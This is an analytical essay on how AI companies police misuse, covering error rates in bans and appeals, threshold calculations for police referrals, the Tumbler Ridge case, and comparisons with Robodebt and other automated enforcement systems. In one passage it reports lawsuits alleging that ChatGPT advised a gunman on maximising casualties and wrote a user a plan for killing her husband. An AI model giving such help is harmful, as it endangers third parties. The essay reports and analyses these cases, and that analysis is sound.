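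Many bans are for reasons other than dangerous use, such as breaching Anthropic's terms of service or signing up from a country it does not serve, and the company does not publish how many bans each reason accounts for. Suppose it banned 10,000 people for apparently planning violence, and half of them were novelists like Daniel. Those 5,000 mistakes would be only 0.04% of all bans, so a 50% error rate in that category would not be noticeable in the totals.

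The success rate of appeals more than tripled between the two periods. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. The mix of reasons could also have changed. A breakdown by reason would help separate these explanations, and a random audit of bans would measure the error rate directly.

Reading every appeal carefully would not be prohibitively expensive. At half an hour each, 398,000 appeals would take 199,000 hours, or six months' work for about 190 full-time reviewers.

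OpenAI does not publish the figures needed for the same calculation. The totals are in spreadsheets that accompany its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, and they cover only the EU and count actions rather than people. One piece of forbidden content can lead to several actions, and OpenAI records warnings in the same category as suspensions. When Google explained a wrongful account suspension in November 2026, it called such suspensions rare but gave no rate.

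### Meta's automated appeals

A company can also let software decide appeals. In March 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and to handle the appeals. Meta later laid off thousands of employees, including people who had done this work, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which is based partly on New York Times reporting.

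Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English from Portugal to nearly a million followers, learned that Meta had flagged their accounts for fraud and deception. Meta rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group called JuneteenthNY, and Meta then banned them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until a newspaper intervened. By July, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a human review appeals.

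Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper had asked about. This is a fair answer to the claim that AI moderation is worse overall, since a petition can't show an error rate, but it doesn't address the complaint about appeals. Suppose human moderators wrongly ban 1,000 people and human appeals reinstate half of them, leaving 500 banned. If AI wrongly bans 870 but automated appeals reinstate a fifth of them, 696 stay banned. These reinstatement rates are invented, but Meta would have to publish the real ones to show that its users are better off. Like any second check, an automated appeal adds little if it examines the same evidence as the first decision.

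### A Google account restored in a day

On 28 November 2026 a software developer called Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool. Millions of people saw the post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to fix the problem. Noah had his account back within a day, according to *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026).

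Google said the suspension was its own mistake, caused by a system that looks for hijacked accounts, and had nothing to do with AI use. The company said users who misuse Gemini or Antigravity normally get a warning and then lose only that service. The case is therefore poor evidence about how Google polices AI misuse, although many developers took it as evidence that they could lose their email and photos for using Google's AI. It is more useful as evidence about redress because, as Sharma points out, most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

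Publicity is an unfair way to decide appeals, since it favours people with an audience over people with a good case. Rodney and Noah both got their accounts back once somebody influential took an interest, though their evidence was no stronger than before. Publicity can still lead a company to correct its system. For example, Google said it would greatly expand verification by text message so that more people could recover suspended accounts themselves.

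Another developer, Ed Andersen, complained that weekend that Google had frozen his payments account when he tried to buy fried chicken with his phone, and that this had stopped his advertising income and then his YouTube earnings. The more services a company ties to one account, the more a user loses to a false positive and the more the company has to restore.

### The EU's rules on appeals

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to explain restrictions, including account closures. The explanation must cover the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term it rests on, whether the company used automated means, and how the user can contest the decision. Online platforms, except small firms, must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff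 must supervise the process.

A user who is still dissatisfied can choose a dispute body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The body should normally decide within 90 days, and it costs the user little or nothing. The platform must take part in good faith, but the decision does not bind it. Hanson, who ran her business from Portugal, should therefore have been able to use such a body even after Meta told her no further review was possible.

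According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This is not the error rate for all moderation decisions, because only persistent users take a dispute this far, and a body may find for the user by default if the platform sends it nothing to examine. The disputes are also a tiny fraction of the decisions these platforms make.

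It is less clear how much the Act helps chatbot users. Its appeal rules apply to services that store users' content and spread it to the public. A custom chatbot in OpenAI's public catalogue fits that description, but a private conversation about hospital drug cupboards may not. OpenAI's report covers ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue, the developer forum and the Sora video tool, and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions". Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered. If Anthropic banned Daniel over his private questions about poison, he could still use its appeal form, but he might have no right to take the case outside the company.

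## Missed threats and the choice of a threshold

Appeals can correct false positives but not false negatives. One of the worst known false negatives at an AI company followed a correct flag.

### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed her messages. Some saw them as red flags, but management decided not to tell the police, and the company only closed her account.

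Canadian police allege that in February 2026 the 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before taking her own life. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) made the earlier ban widely known.

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter on 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which the company then required for a referral. Once the killer's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, despite a system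 meant to catch banned users who return. It gave that account to the police.

OpenAI had adopted its current, more flexible criteria by the time of the letter. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June account today, it would refer it. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

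O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may well have loosened its criteria before the killings. If it did, it could have applied the new ones to accounts it had already banned, and by its own assessment it would then have referred this account. Her letter does not mention any review of banned accounts.

The June decision was harder to make than it looks now. If, for example, 500 accounts that month contained similar scenes and only one belonged to a future killer, the reviewers would have had to report 499 other people to be sure of reporting her. OpenAI has not published how many such accounts there actually were, and nobody can know whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack in February.

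The reviewers may have applied their rule correctly. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, OpenAI's earlier public standard allowed a report when a reviewer found an imminent threat to others, and an attack eight months away is hardly imminent. If so, the fault was in the rule, because a test of imminence will miss people who take a long time to act.

### Failing to detect and failing to act

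An enforcer can miss a dangerous person because its software never flags her, or because it responds too weakly to a correct flag. Both happened in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI detected the first account but did not refer it to police, and it did not detect the second account until after the killings.

The two failures need different fixes. A more sensitive classifier would not have helped with the first account, which the software had already flagged, and it would have given the reviewers more files to read. The reviewers needed better criteria for referring cases. Catching the second account required better detection of returning users. O'Leary promised to work on both and to reassess the automated systems' thresholds periodically. Reassessing the thresholds might catch other dangerous users, but it addresses a failure that did not occur in June.

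In the Las Vegas bombing of 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck full of fuel and fireworks, which exploded and injured seven bystanders. According to The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), ChatGPT had not detected that it was assisting a violent act, and an OpenAI investigator looked for his account only after police had named him. Better reviewers could not have helped, because nothing had been flagged for them to review.

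Several lawsuits allege a different failure, in which the chatbot itself assisted the attacker. OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) reports that families of people shot at Florida State University claim ChatGPT advised the gunman on weapons, timing and ways to maximise casualties. OpenAI denies responsibility. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, claims that the chatbot fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts* reports that families in Tumbler Ridge have also taken legal action. If the claims about ChatGPT's advice are true, the chatbot failed to apply even a refusal, the mildest sanction a company has, which would have come before any referral.

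### Michigan's pandemic losses

Weak enforcement also has victims in the benefits system. Michigan's unemployment agency, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, missed real fraud during the pandemic. It paid $39 billion to 3.5 million residents, and in January 2022 Bridge Michigan put the state's unemployment fraud at $8.5 billion. In the agency's defence, a hastily drafted federal law had let claimants vouch for their own eligibility just as criminals were adopting sophisticated new methods.

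State auditors also found at least $3.9 billion in improper payments caused by the agency's own error rather than fraud. The agency had used the wrong eligibility criteria for a pandemic programme and did not change them until March 2021, although the US Department of Labor had warned it of "urgent" problems in June 2020. By then it had paid about 347,000 people who did not qualify, an average of roughly $11,000 each, and the auditors expected little of the money to be recovered.

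The public bore most of that loss, but claimants suffered too. The agency warned more than 648,000 of them that they might have to repay benefits because of its mistake, and only later granted waivers. An agency that fails to check claims before paying them may try to recover the money after honest people have already spent it.

### A rule for the threshold

An enforcer that wants to balance the two kinds of error has to decide how much worse one is than the other. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is really dangerous, C the cost of acting against someone innocent, and M the cost of a miss. If the enforcer acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)C, because it does wrong only if the person is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is pM. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)C, which can be rearranged as:

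p > C / (C + M)

If a missed threat and a wrongful action are equally bad, the enforcer should act when the probability that someone is a threat exceeds 50%. If a miss is 1,000 times worse, it should act when the probability exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, it can act wrongly against nearly 1,000 people for each person it is right to act against. The ratio will be lower if many of the people it acts against are well above the threshold, but when an offence is rare, most of them may be close to it.

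The rule requires much more certainty for benefit fraud, where a missed case loses money rather than lives. If a false finding of fraud does as much harm as a missed fraud, an agency needs to be more than 50% sure before accusing anyone. Michigan's penalties could reach four times the disputed benefit, which suggests an even higher threshold. Yet only 15% of the fraud findings made by its computer system alone were upheld in the final review. The pandemic losses are a good reason to check claims before paying them, but they do not justify accusations with so little support.

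The earlier example of a hypothetical chatbot detector shows what the rule implies for violence. The detector scanned 1.2 billion users, of whom 1,200 were planning an attack, and further checks removed most of the false flags. The table gives each wrongful action a weight of 1 and each miss a weight of 1,000, and does not count the checks themselves.

| The company acts | Innocent people it acts against | Planners it misses | Total cost |
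|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200,000 |
| After one check | 1,200,000 | 120 | 1,320,000 |
| After two checks | 12,000 | 228 | 240,000 |
| After three checks | 120 | 325 | 325,120 |

Acting on every flag from the first check is slightly worse than doing nothing. Using two checks is by far the best choice. A third check spares nearly 11,900 innocent people but misses another 97 planners, so it is worth adding only if a miss is less than about 120 times as bad as a wrongful action. Anyone who believes that a miss is 1,000 times worse than a wrongful police report should therefore want the company to report about 13,000 people, some 12,000 of them innocent. Someone who finds that unacceptable has probably underestimated the harm of a police report or objects to something the rule does not count.

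The same rule can be used to infer from a company's threshold how it weighs the two errors. If a company refers users only when it thinks the chance of violence is at least 10%, it is treating a miss as nine times as bad as a wrongful referral. OpenAI has not published a number for its test of an "imminent and credible risk", so outsiders cannot work out the ratio it implies.

In practice p is hard to know. A classifier's score of 0.8 does not mean that Daniel, the novelist, has an 80% chance of being a poisoner. To turn scores into probabilities, a company would have to find out what share of people with similar scores were dangerous, which it rarely learns.

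### A blocked answer, a ban and a police report

The same suspicion can justify one sanction and not another, because sanctions differ in C and in how much of the harm they prevent. The basic rule assumes that acting against a dangerous person always stops her. If a sanction prevents only a share e of the harm, the threshold becomes C / (C + eM).

Suppose a miss costs 1,000,000, on a scale where a wrongly blocked answer costs 1. The other figures in this table are equally hypothetical.

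| Sanction | Cost if wrong | Threshold if it always prevents the harm | Share of the harm it really prevents | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked answer | 1 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Ban | 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| Police report | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 2% |

A company can block an answer on very slight suspicion, but it needs much better evidence to call the police. In the third column, the company must be 100 times as certain to report a user as to ban one, but the two thresholds are nearly the same once the table accounts for how little a ban does to stop a shooting. On these numbers, banning a user without reporting them is right only when the probability that they pose a real danger is between 1% and 2%.

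The Tumbler Ridge case makes the low figure for bans plausible, because the ban did not keep the killer off ChatGPT or away from weapons. A ban can also make someone harder to monitor, since the company no longer sees what they write unless it finds their next account. Bans are far more useful against people who need the model itself, such as criminals who use it to write malicious software. In those cases, the threshold for a ban could be much lower than the threshold for a referral.

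The rule allows mild restrictions on almost no evidence about the individual, and OpenAI has recently imposed some. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they showed no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that all users will get less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. If a user seems fixated on hurting someone, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Daniel will find some of his research harder, but he can find most of the missing detail in a library.

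### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. An innocent man whose door the police break down is harmed for the safety of strangers and gets nothing in return, and he may belong to a group that the detector flags unusually often. Criminal courts do not convict people on a 0.1% chance of guilt, however terrible the crime. A referral is only a request to investigate, so a much lower standard is defensible, but only if the police treat the suspicion as unproven. Even then, an average value for C hides large differences between people. A police visit might do Daniel little harm, but it could be dangerous for someone in the middle of a psychotic episode.

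Referrals may also deter people from seeking help. Someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may tell a chatbot before he tells anybody else. In her letter, O'Leary promised that ChatGPT would direct users in distress to support in their own communities, which can work only if they are willing to talk. The detector also cannot flag what users don't say. Suppose that 10,000 such people confide in a chatbot each year and that it steers 50 of them away from violence. If fear of the police silences a fifth of the 10,000, and they are typical of the group, ten more people will hurt someone each year. The company's referrals would then have to prevent more than ten attacks a year to reduce violence overall. These numbers are invented, and the real effect could be trivial or large.

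The rule treats each flag separately, but investigators have to deal with all of them. Once officers have a backlog, extra reports can delay urgent cases, so C rises with the number of reports. A threshold that suits one company may therefore be too low once every company uses it or a law makes referrals compulsory.

### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million users. The company made far more child-safety reports, 126,597 in the first half of the year. But OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists only 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in those six months, so OpenAI now seems to approach the police about urgent dangers much more often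 than they approach it.

The company says its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to an arrest or charge, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Two hundred referrals could include 150 real plots or five. Readers also cannot tell whether the looser criteria have increased the number of referrals.

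Arrest figures would help show how many referrals were right, but they would not be conclusive. If police arrest a man before the date of his supposed attack and no attack happens, they may have prevented a murder or locked up someone who was never going to commit one. Investigators can sometimes tell which from other evidence, such as a weapon or a payment to an accomplice.

OpenAI would also learn nothing from the outcomes of referrals about the people it did not refer. It can count some of those misses by searching its records whenever police name an attacker, as it did after Las Vegas and Tumbler Ridge. That would leave out attackers who never used ChatGPT under a traceable identity, but it is one of the few ways to measure false negatives.

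OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and an update every six months. It said the report would contain "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing referral outcomes or error rates.

### The arrest in Espírito Santo

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupted plots by linking to two news stories. One concerns a 36-year-old man in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. In Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026), police officers quoted by name said he had used ChatGPT as a kind of diary, writing that he would hire a gunman to kill his eight-year-old son to stop paying child support. He also mentioned attacks on schools, churches and public officials. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry, and the ministry passed the case to the state police.

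The police received the report on 16 June 2026. The man had given 20 June as the date of the killing, and police arrested him on the 19th as he left work. According to Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026), he had written that he already had a gun, a rope and cyanide. He admitted the conversations but denied that he meant to kill the boy. Officers seized his phone to find out whether he had hired anybody. Neither newspaper mentions police finding a weapon.

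What happened next is less certain. Rijo summarises a story from open.kg, a Kyrgyz news site that cites the BBC. By that account, the man spent 54 days in custody and was freed on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators what the man typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

If the lawyer is right about the replies, the investigators lacked evidence that could count for or against the man. The chatbot's answers might show that he was writing fiction or had agreed to get help, or that he had asked for practical advice and received it. OpenAI could supply both sides of a conversation without revealing anything about other users.

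The referral was still easy to justify when OpenAI made it. The man had named a victim, a method and a date only days away, so the chance of real danger was very likely at least the 2% in the table. The decision may have been right even if he is innocent. But in that case his 54 days in custody are part of the harm done by a wrongful referral, although OpenAI had no say in how long Brazil would hold him. A company that counts only the inconvenience of a police interview will set its referral threshold too low.

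OpenAI's second example is a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. It may be the case described in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-written summary of how OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he described a detailed plan to murder his ex-girlfriend. Plans as explicit as his and the Brazilian man's would probably have met OpenAI's old criteria too. The looser criteria matter most for users who never spell out a plan, and OpenAI has not yet published a case in which they led to the referral of such a user.

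## The argument from past inquiries to AI misuse policing

AI companies publish too little for outsiders to measure how often their bans and referrals are wrong. The main alternative is to reason from older systems whose failures investigators have examined. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on AI agents, argues that people affected by an agent with no registered identity are in the same position as Robodebt's debtors, because they have no record against which to test its decision. The paper borrows the phrase "algorithmic grey holes" from Van Toorn and Carney, who use it for situations that legal remedies effectively cannot reach.

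Applied to AI companies, the argument has four steps:

1. The investigated systems failed through amplified error, reversed burdens of proof, opacity and weak redress.
2. These failures came from four structural features: mass reach, cheap accusation, costly defence, and an enforcer that does not bear the cost of its errors.
3. AI misuse policing shares those features.
4. It will therefore tend to fail in the same ways unless something prevents it.

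This is an argument from analogy. In a 1963 book on models and analogies in science, the philosopher Mary Hesse separated the properties two things share from those on which they differ and those not yet compared. A long list of shared properties proves little by itself. The philosopher Paul Bartha asks for an explanation of how the shared properties produced the outcome in the familiar case, and for a check that no known difference prevents them from doing so in the new one. Robodebt ran on computers, as ChatGPT does, but this similarity adds very little to the argument, since calculating the debts by computer was not enough to make them false.

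### How well the cases fit

The first premise is mostly true. Robodebt had all four failures, and MiDAS, Michigan's fraud system, came close. The Dutch childcare scandal is a weaker example of amplified error, because officials made the decisions and much of the harm came from a harsh rule that the courts allowed them to apply. HMRC's child benefit exercise is a weaker example of poor redress, because within months HMRC restored most of the payments it had wrongly stopped.

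The second premise is more open to attack, because it is about causes.

### Bad policy or bad machinery?

Many people who have studied Robodebt blame the government far more than the software. In *A failure of artificial intelligence* (2021), Graycar and Masters call the process malign and think it was meant, directly or collaterally, to harm and stigmatise welfare recipients. Whiteford (2021) analyses it as a policy failure. Moynihan, in *Robodebt*, blames "clawback logic", the drive to recover whatever the state believes it has overpaid. He expects automation to go badly wrong once that drive outweighs every other value.

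The technology was also primitive, since Robodebt and MiDAS both relied on simple averaging. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, a speaker named Hagen complains that people have labelled all AI in government as evil because somebody once attached "Robo" to a debt problem.

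The inquiries' proposed remedies support these critics. Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme deal directly with automated decisions, while 13 concern government lawyers and their advice. The Tweede Kamer's committee on Dutch fraud policy blamed both journalists and members of parliament for pushing the government to be tougher. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) concludes that stronger institutions, including a public service willing to give unwelcome advice, are probably the best protection.

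However, the Royal Commission did put some of the blame on automation. IDM reports that the Commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". The premise also doesn't depend on sophisticated software, because the four features in the premise describe an arrangement between an accuser and the people accused, which a simple program can create as easily as a language model can.

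### What a false accusation can earn

A short calculation shows how the features could cause harm without any malice. Suppose an agency demands a sum V from everyone it flags, and a share p of them owe it and pay. A share s of the innocent also pay, because they cannot disprove the debt. Each accusation costs the agency an amount a to make, and each innocent person it accuses costs it k in compensation and other penalties. The agency's average gain per accusation is:

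gain = pV + (1 − p)(sV − k) − a

Suppose V is $2,000 and p is 10%. If an official spends $300 investigating each case and clears every innocent person, s and k are zero and the agency loses $100 per case, so it will investigate only stronger suspicions. If a program makes each accusation for $2 and 30% of the innocent people pay, the agency gains $738 per case, including $540 from people who owed nothing. If each false accusation also cost the agency $1,000, it would lose $162 per case and have a reason to stop.

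An official in this example can believe that every debt is real. She sees income rise after the program replaces the investigators, and her budget doesn't separate money the agency was owed from money it wasn't. Australia's expected savings also depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The critics are still right that the four features don't explain everything. The features created a temptation, but the government would not have given in to it for so long without misleading advice and political pressure. The premise is easier to defend if it says that the features made the failures more likely and much larger, while law and politics determined whether anyone stopped them.

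AI companies lack one check that eventually worked in Australia, where a court could compare income averaging with a statute and find it unlawful. An AI company writes its own terms of service, usually broadly, so a wrongly banned user will find it much harder to show that the company broke a rule.

### Only disasters get an inquiry

The inference is also weak because governments hold inquiries into systems that have already failed, not into benefits programs that have run without trouble for ten years. Inquiries can therefore show how common the four features are among disasters, but the argument depends on how often systems with those features end in disaster.

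Suppose ten of 200 systems become disasters, and nine of those ten have all four features. The table shows two situations in which investigators would find this.

| | 60 of the 200 systems have the features | 190 of the 200 have them |
|---|---|---|
| Disasters among systems with the features | 9 of 60 (15%) | 9 of 190 (about 5%) |
| Disasters among the other systems | 1 of 140 (0.7%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |

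In the first situation, the features make a disaster about 20 times as likely. In the second, systems with the features are safer than those without them. Investigators who looked only at the ten disasters could not tell the two situations apart.

Some failures also stay hidden because few victims can bring about an inquiry on the scale of Robodebt's, which required more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes *K.W.*, a benefits case in which people lost 20–30% of their support without explanation. During a long class action, the American Civil Liberties Union had to reverse-engineer the system with experts to show that many of its decisions were essentially arbitrary. Eppink, one of the lawyers, later told the US Senate that "Decades-long class actions by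 indigent families are not a viable plan" for governing AI.

Access to evidence probably affects which failures become known. In a list of disputes over government benefits, *Beyond Explanation* (2026) reports that the people who challenged Robodebt, MiDAS and the Idaho system in the *K.W.* case had full access to the evidence and succeeded, while those who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system had no access and failed. This does not show that the Indiana challengers were right, but if they were, a count of proven failures would miss their case. A list of disputes also leaves out any system that nobody challenged.

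Complaints about AI have the same limitation. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which sorts harms that people report on social media, has separate categories for wrongful bans and for having no human to appeal to. These reports are good evidence that users experience these problems, but users rarely post about a ban they deserved or a flag that a reviewer dismissed.

The best reply to the selection problem is to compare a system with itself before and after a change. When a department changes one part of its process, the comparison provides evidence about that part, whether or not an inquiry would ever have examined the department. Australia already matched claimants' declarations with tax records before Robodebt, and the main change was that staff no longer had to confirm a debt. At HMRC, the share of investigated parents who were ineligible fell from 61% in the pilot to 39% in the rollout,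 which was run differently. These comparisons aren't experiments, because other things changed too, but they don't depend on how many other systems work well.

The inquiries therefore support the claim that an arrangement of this kind can fail, and they explain how, but they can't be used to estimate how likely any AI company is to repeat the failure.

### Speed cameras and payment cards

The evidence also includes automated systems that work. A speed camera photographs cars that exceed a set speed, and the authorities then send each car's registered keeper a notice. In 2010 Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of these cameras for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Crashes near the cameras fell by 8–49%, and crashes that killed or seriously injured someone fell by 11–44%. The studies were of moderate quality at best, but their results were consistent.

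Speed cameras let authorities check millions of drivers and accuse them cheaply, much as Robodebt did with claimants. But a camera measures the offence itself, whereas Robodebt's averaging produced only a guess at what someone earned in a fortnight. The driver can usually see the photograph, the fine is modest, and a court can hear her case. In Britain the vehicle's keeper must name the driver, but refusing is a separate offence and does not prove that anyone was speeding.

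The technology is not enough without these conditions. In 2014 The Baltimore Sun revealed an audit that had found errors in more than 10% of the tickets from the city's cameras in 2012, although officials had put the rate below 0.25%. One driver had received a ticket even though the city's own video showed his car standing still at a red light.

Payment-card fraud detection is a closer comparison, because a bank also has to infer intent from a pattern. Its software scores each payment as it happens and blocks the most suspicious ones. According to the trade body UK Finance, the British industry prevented £1.25 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2023 and lost about £709 million, so it stopped 64% of the attempted fraud by value. These are the industry's own figures, and they exclude honest customers whose payments were blocked. The consultancy Javelin once estimated that only one fraud alert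 in five was correct.

Customers mostly tolerate a precision of 20% for blocked payments, though it would be a scandal for debt notices. A customer can often clear herself by answering a text message. The bank loses income if she puts the purchase on another card, and it must refund most unauthorised payments, so it has a strong reason to avoid both wrongful blocks and missed fraud. It soon learns about both errors because honest customers confirm blocked payments and victims report charges they don't recognise.

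| | Speed camera | Card-fraud detection | Robodebt | Chatbot ban or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass reach | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cheap accusation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for a ban, less so for a referral |
| What an innocent person must do | Check a photograph and contest the fine | Answer a message | Find payslips up to five years old | Explain what she meant |
| Who bears most of the cost of a false accusation | The driver, up to a limited fine | The customer for a few minutes, and the bank | The claimant | The user |
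| How the enforcer learns what it missed | Traffic surveys and crash records | Victims report the fraud | Rarely | Often only after an attack |

The two successful systems also have mass reach and can accuse people with little effort, so those features cannot be enough to cause a disaster. The likely causes are that the accused find it hard to defend themselves and that the enforcer leaves other people to bear the harm from its errors. The table also suggests a cause that the second premise omits, which is that the enforcer does not find out when it was wrong. Two successes are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a random sample, because they are among the best-measured systems.

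The comparison gives different results for different sanctions by AI companies. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model resembles a blocked payment because it is immediate and visible, and the user can work around it. Bans and referrals are more like Robodebt, because the user must disprove a claim about her past conduct or intentions, and the enforcer seldom learns the truth.

### Nearer comparisons

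Some writers on AI misuse think banks and internet companies are better models than benefits agencies. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) uses two US laws as precedents for monitoring for the most catastrophic misuse. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and report certain transactions, and another law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they detect. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in 1974, partly because it did not give the government direct access to the records without legal process.

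These precedents show that a legislature can order private companies to report customers without necessarily violating the US constitution. They provide much less evidence about whether the reports are accurate, and the banking figures are not encouraging. Anthony (2026), an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who opposes the system, told Congress that banks had filed 28.7 million reports and that only 275 investigations had begun with one, or about one for every 104,000 reports. The investigation count understates how useful the reports are, because it covers only cases at the US tax authority and leaves out investigations that began in another way and later used a report. Even so, the figures suggest that laws that punish only a failure to report may lead companies to report too much.

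In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Canadian law professor Robert Diab rejects the comparison with banks and doctors. He argues that detecting violent intent in a conversation means interpreting language and predicting behaviour with far less information than those professions have. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had only the killer's chats, while police had made several mental-health calls to her home and had once seized guns from the household. Police returned the guns after their lawful owner petitioned for them. She had also been hospitalised involuntarily more than once.

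Diab's objection weakens the analogy with banks but strengthens the one with Robodebt. A yearly income total didn't show the weeks when a claimant earned nothing, and a chat log shows almost nothing about a user's life beyond what she types. In both cases the record is real, but it isn't enough on its own to support the enforcer's conclusion.

### Are private companies different?

The first objection to the third premise is that AI companies are businesses that want to keep their customers, and a chatbot user can leave, unlike someone claiming unemployment benefit. Public criticism can also work quickly. According to *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Anthropic agreed within days of releasing Fable 5 to tell users when it was blocking or downgrading their requests. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for nearly three years after newspapers had widely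 reported wrong debts.

But a company can lose much less from a wrongful ban than the user does. Suppose that a wrongful ban costs a freelance programmer $5,000 in lost work and costs the company $240 in lost subscription fees, while a missed attack costs $10 million. Under the threshold rule, a company that counted all these costs would ban a user if the chance of an attack were above about 0.05%. If it counted only its own $240 loss from a wrongful ban but still had to pay the full $10 million for a missed attack, the threshold would fall to about 0.0024%, which is 22 times lower.

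A company could also be biased towards too many misses, because it may not face the full consequences of a miss. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, points out that no clear legal framework requires AI companies to alert the authorities to potentially dangerous behaviour, and that companies that misjudge a case face no enforceable consequences. The lawsuits over past attacks may change that. Either way, the company sets its threshold according to the consequences it faces itself, so it is unlikely to balance the two errors correctly unless those consequences happen to match the harm.

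Private companies are also free from duties that bind the state. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law article first published in 2019, describes two sides of the due-process problem: governments hand decisions to private firms that design code, and private firms hold significant power that governments do not regulate. A user may therefore have fewer rights against a chatbot company than a claimant had against Australia's government.

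### Mild sanctions and severe ones

The strongest objection to the third premise is that most AI sanctions are mild. A classifier that only diverts requests to a slightly weaker model won't make anyone lose their home, so citing Robodebt against it compares two very different harms.

The objection fails for referrals, because they pass a company's suspicion to people with the power to arrest. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) describes a Florida woman whose messages to Claude threatened an armed attack on the sheriff's office. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities. In September 2026 officers arrested her on a charge of making written threats. She may well have been dangerous, but some laws on threats require that another person could see the threat,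 and the paper notes that it is legally unclear whether words written only to an AI meet that test.

Their study also shows how opaque these decisions are. Three of the co-authors assessed 27 public documents from six US companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI's documents state that people decide whether to refer a user. Its safety notice also limits referrals to imminent risks to life or physical safety, which no other company's documents do, but its privacy policy allows sharing for broader reasons, and the company does not explain which document takes precedence. Anthropic's wording covers serious harm to property as well as people. None of the six disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral, or whether it tells the user afterwards.

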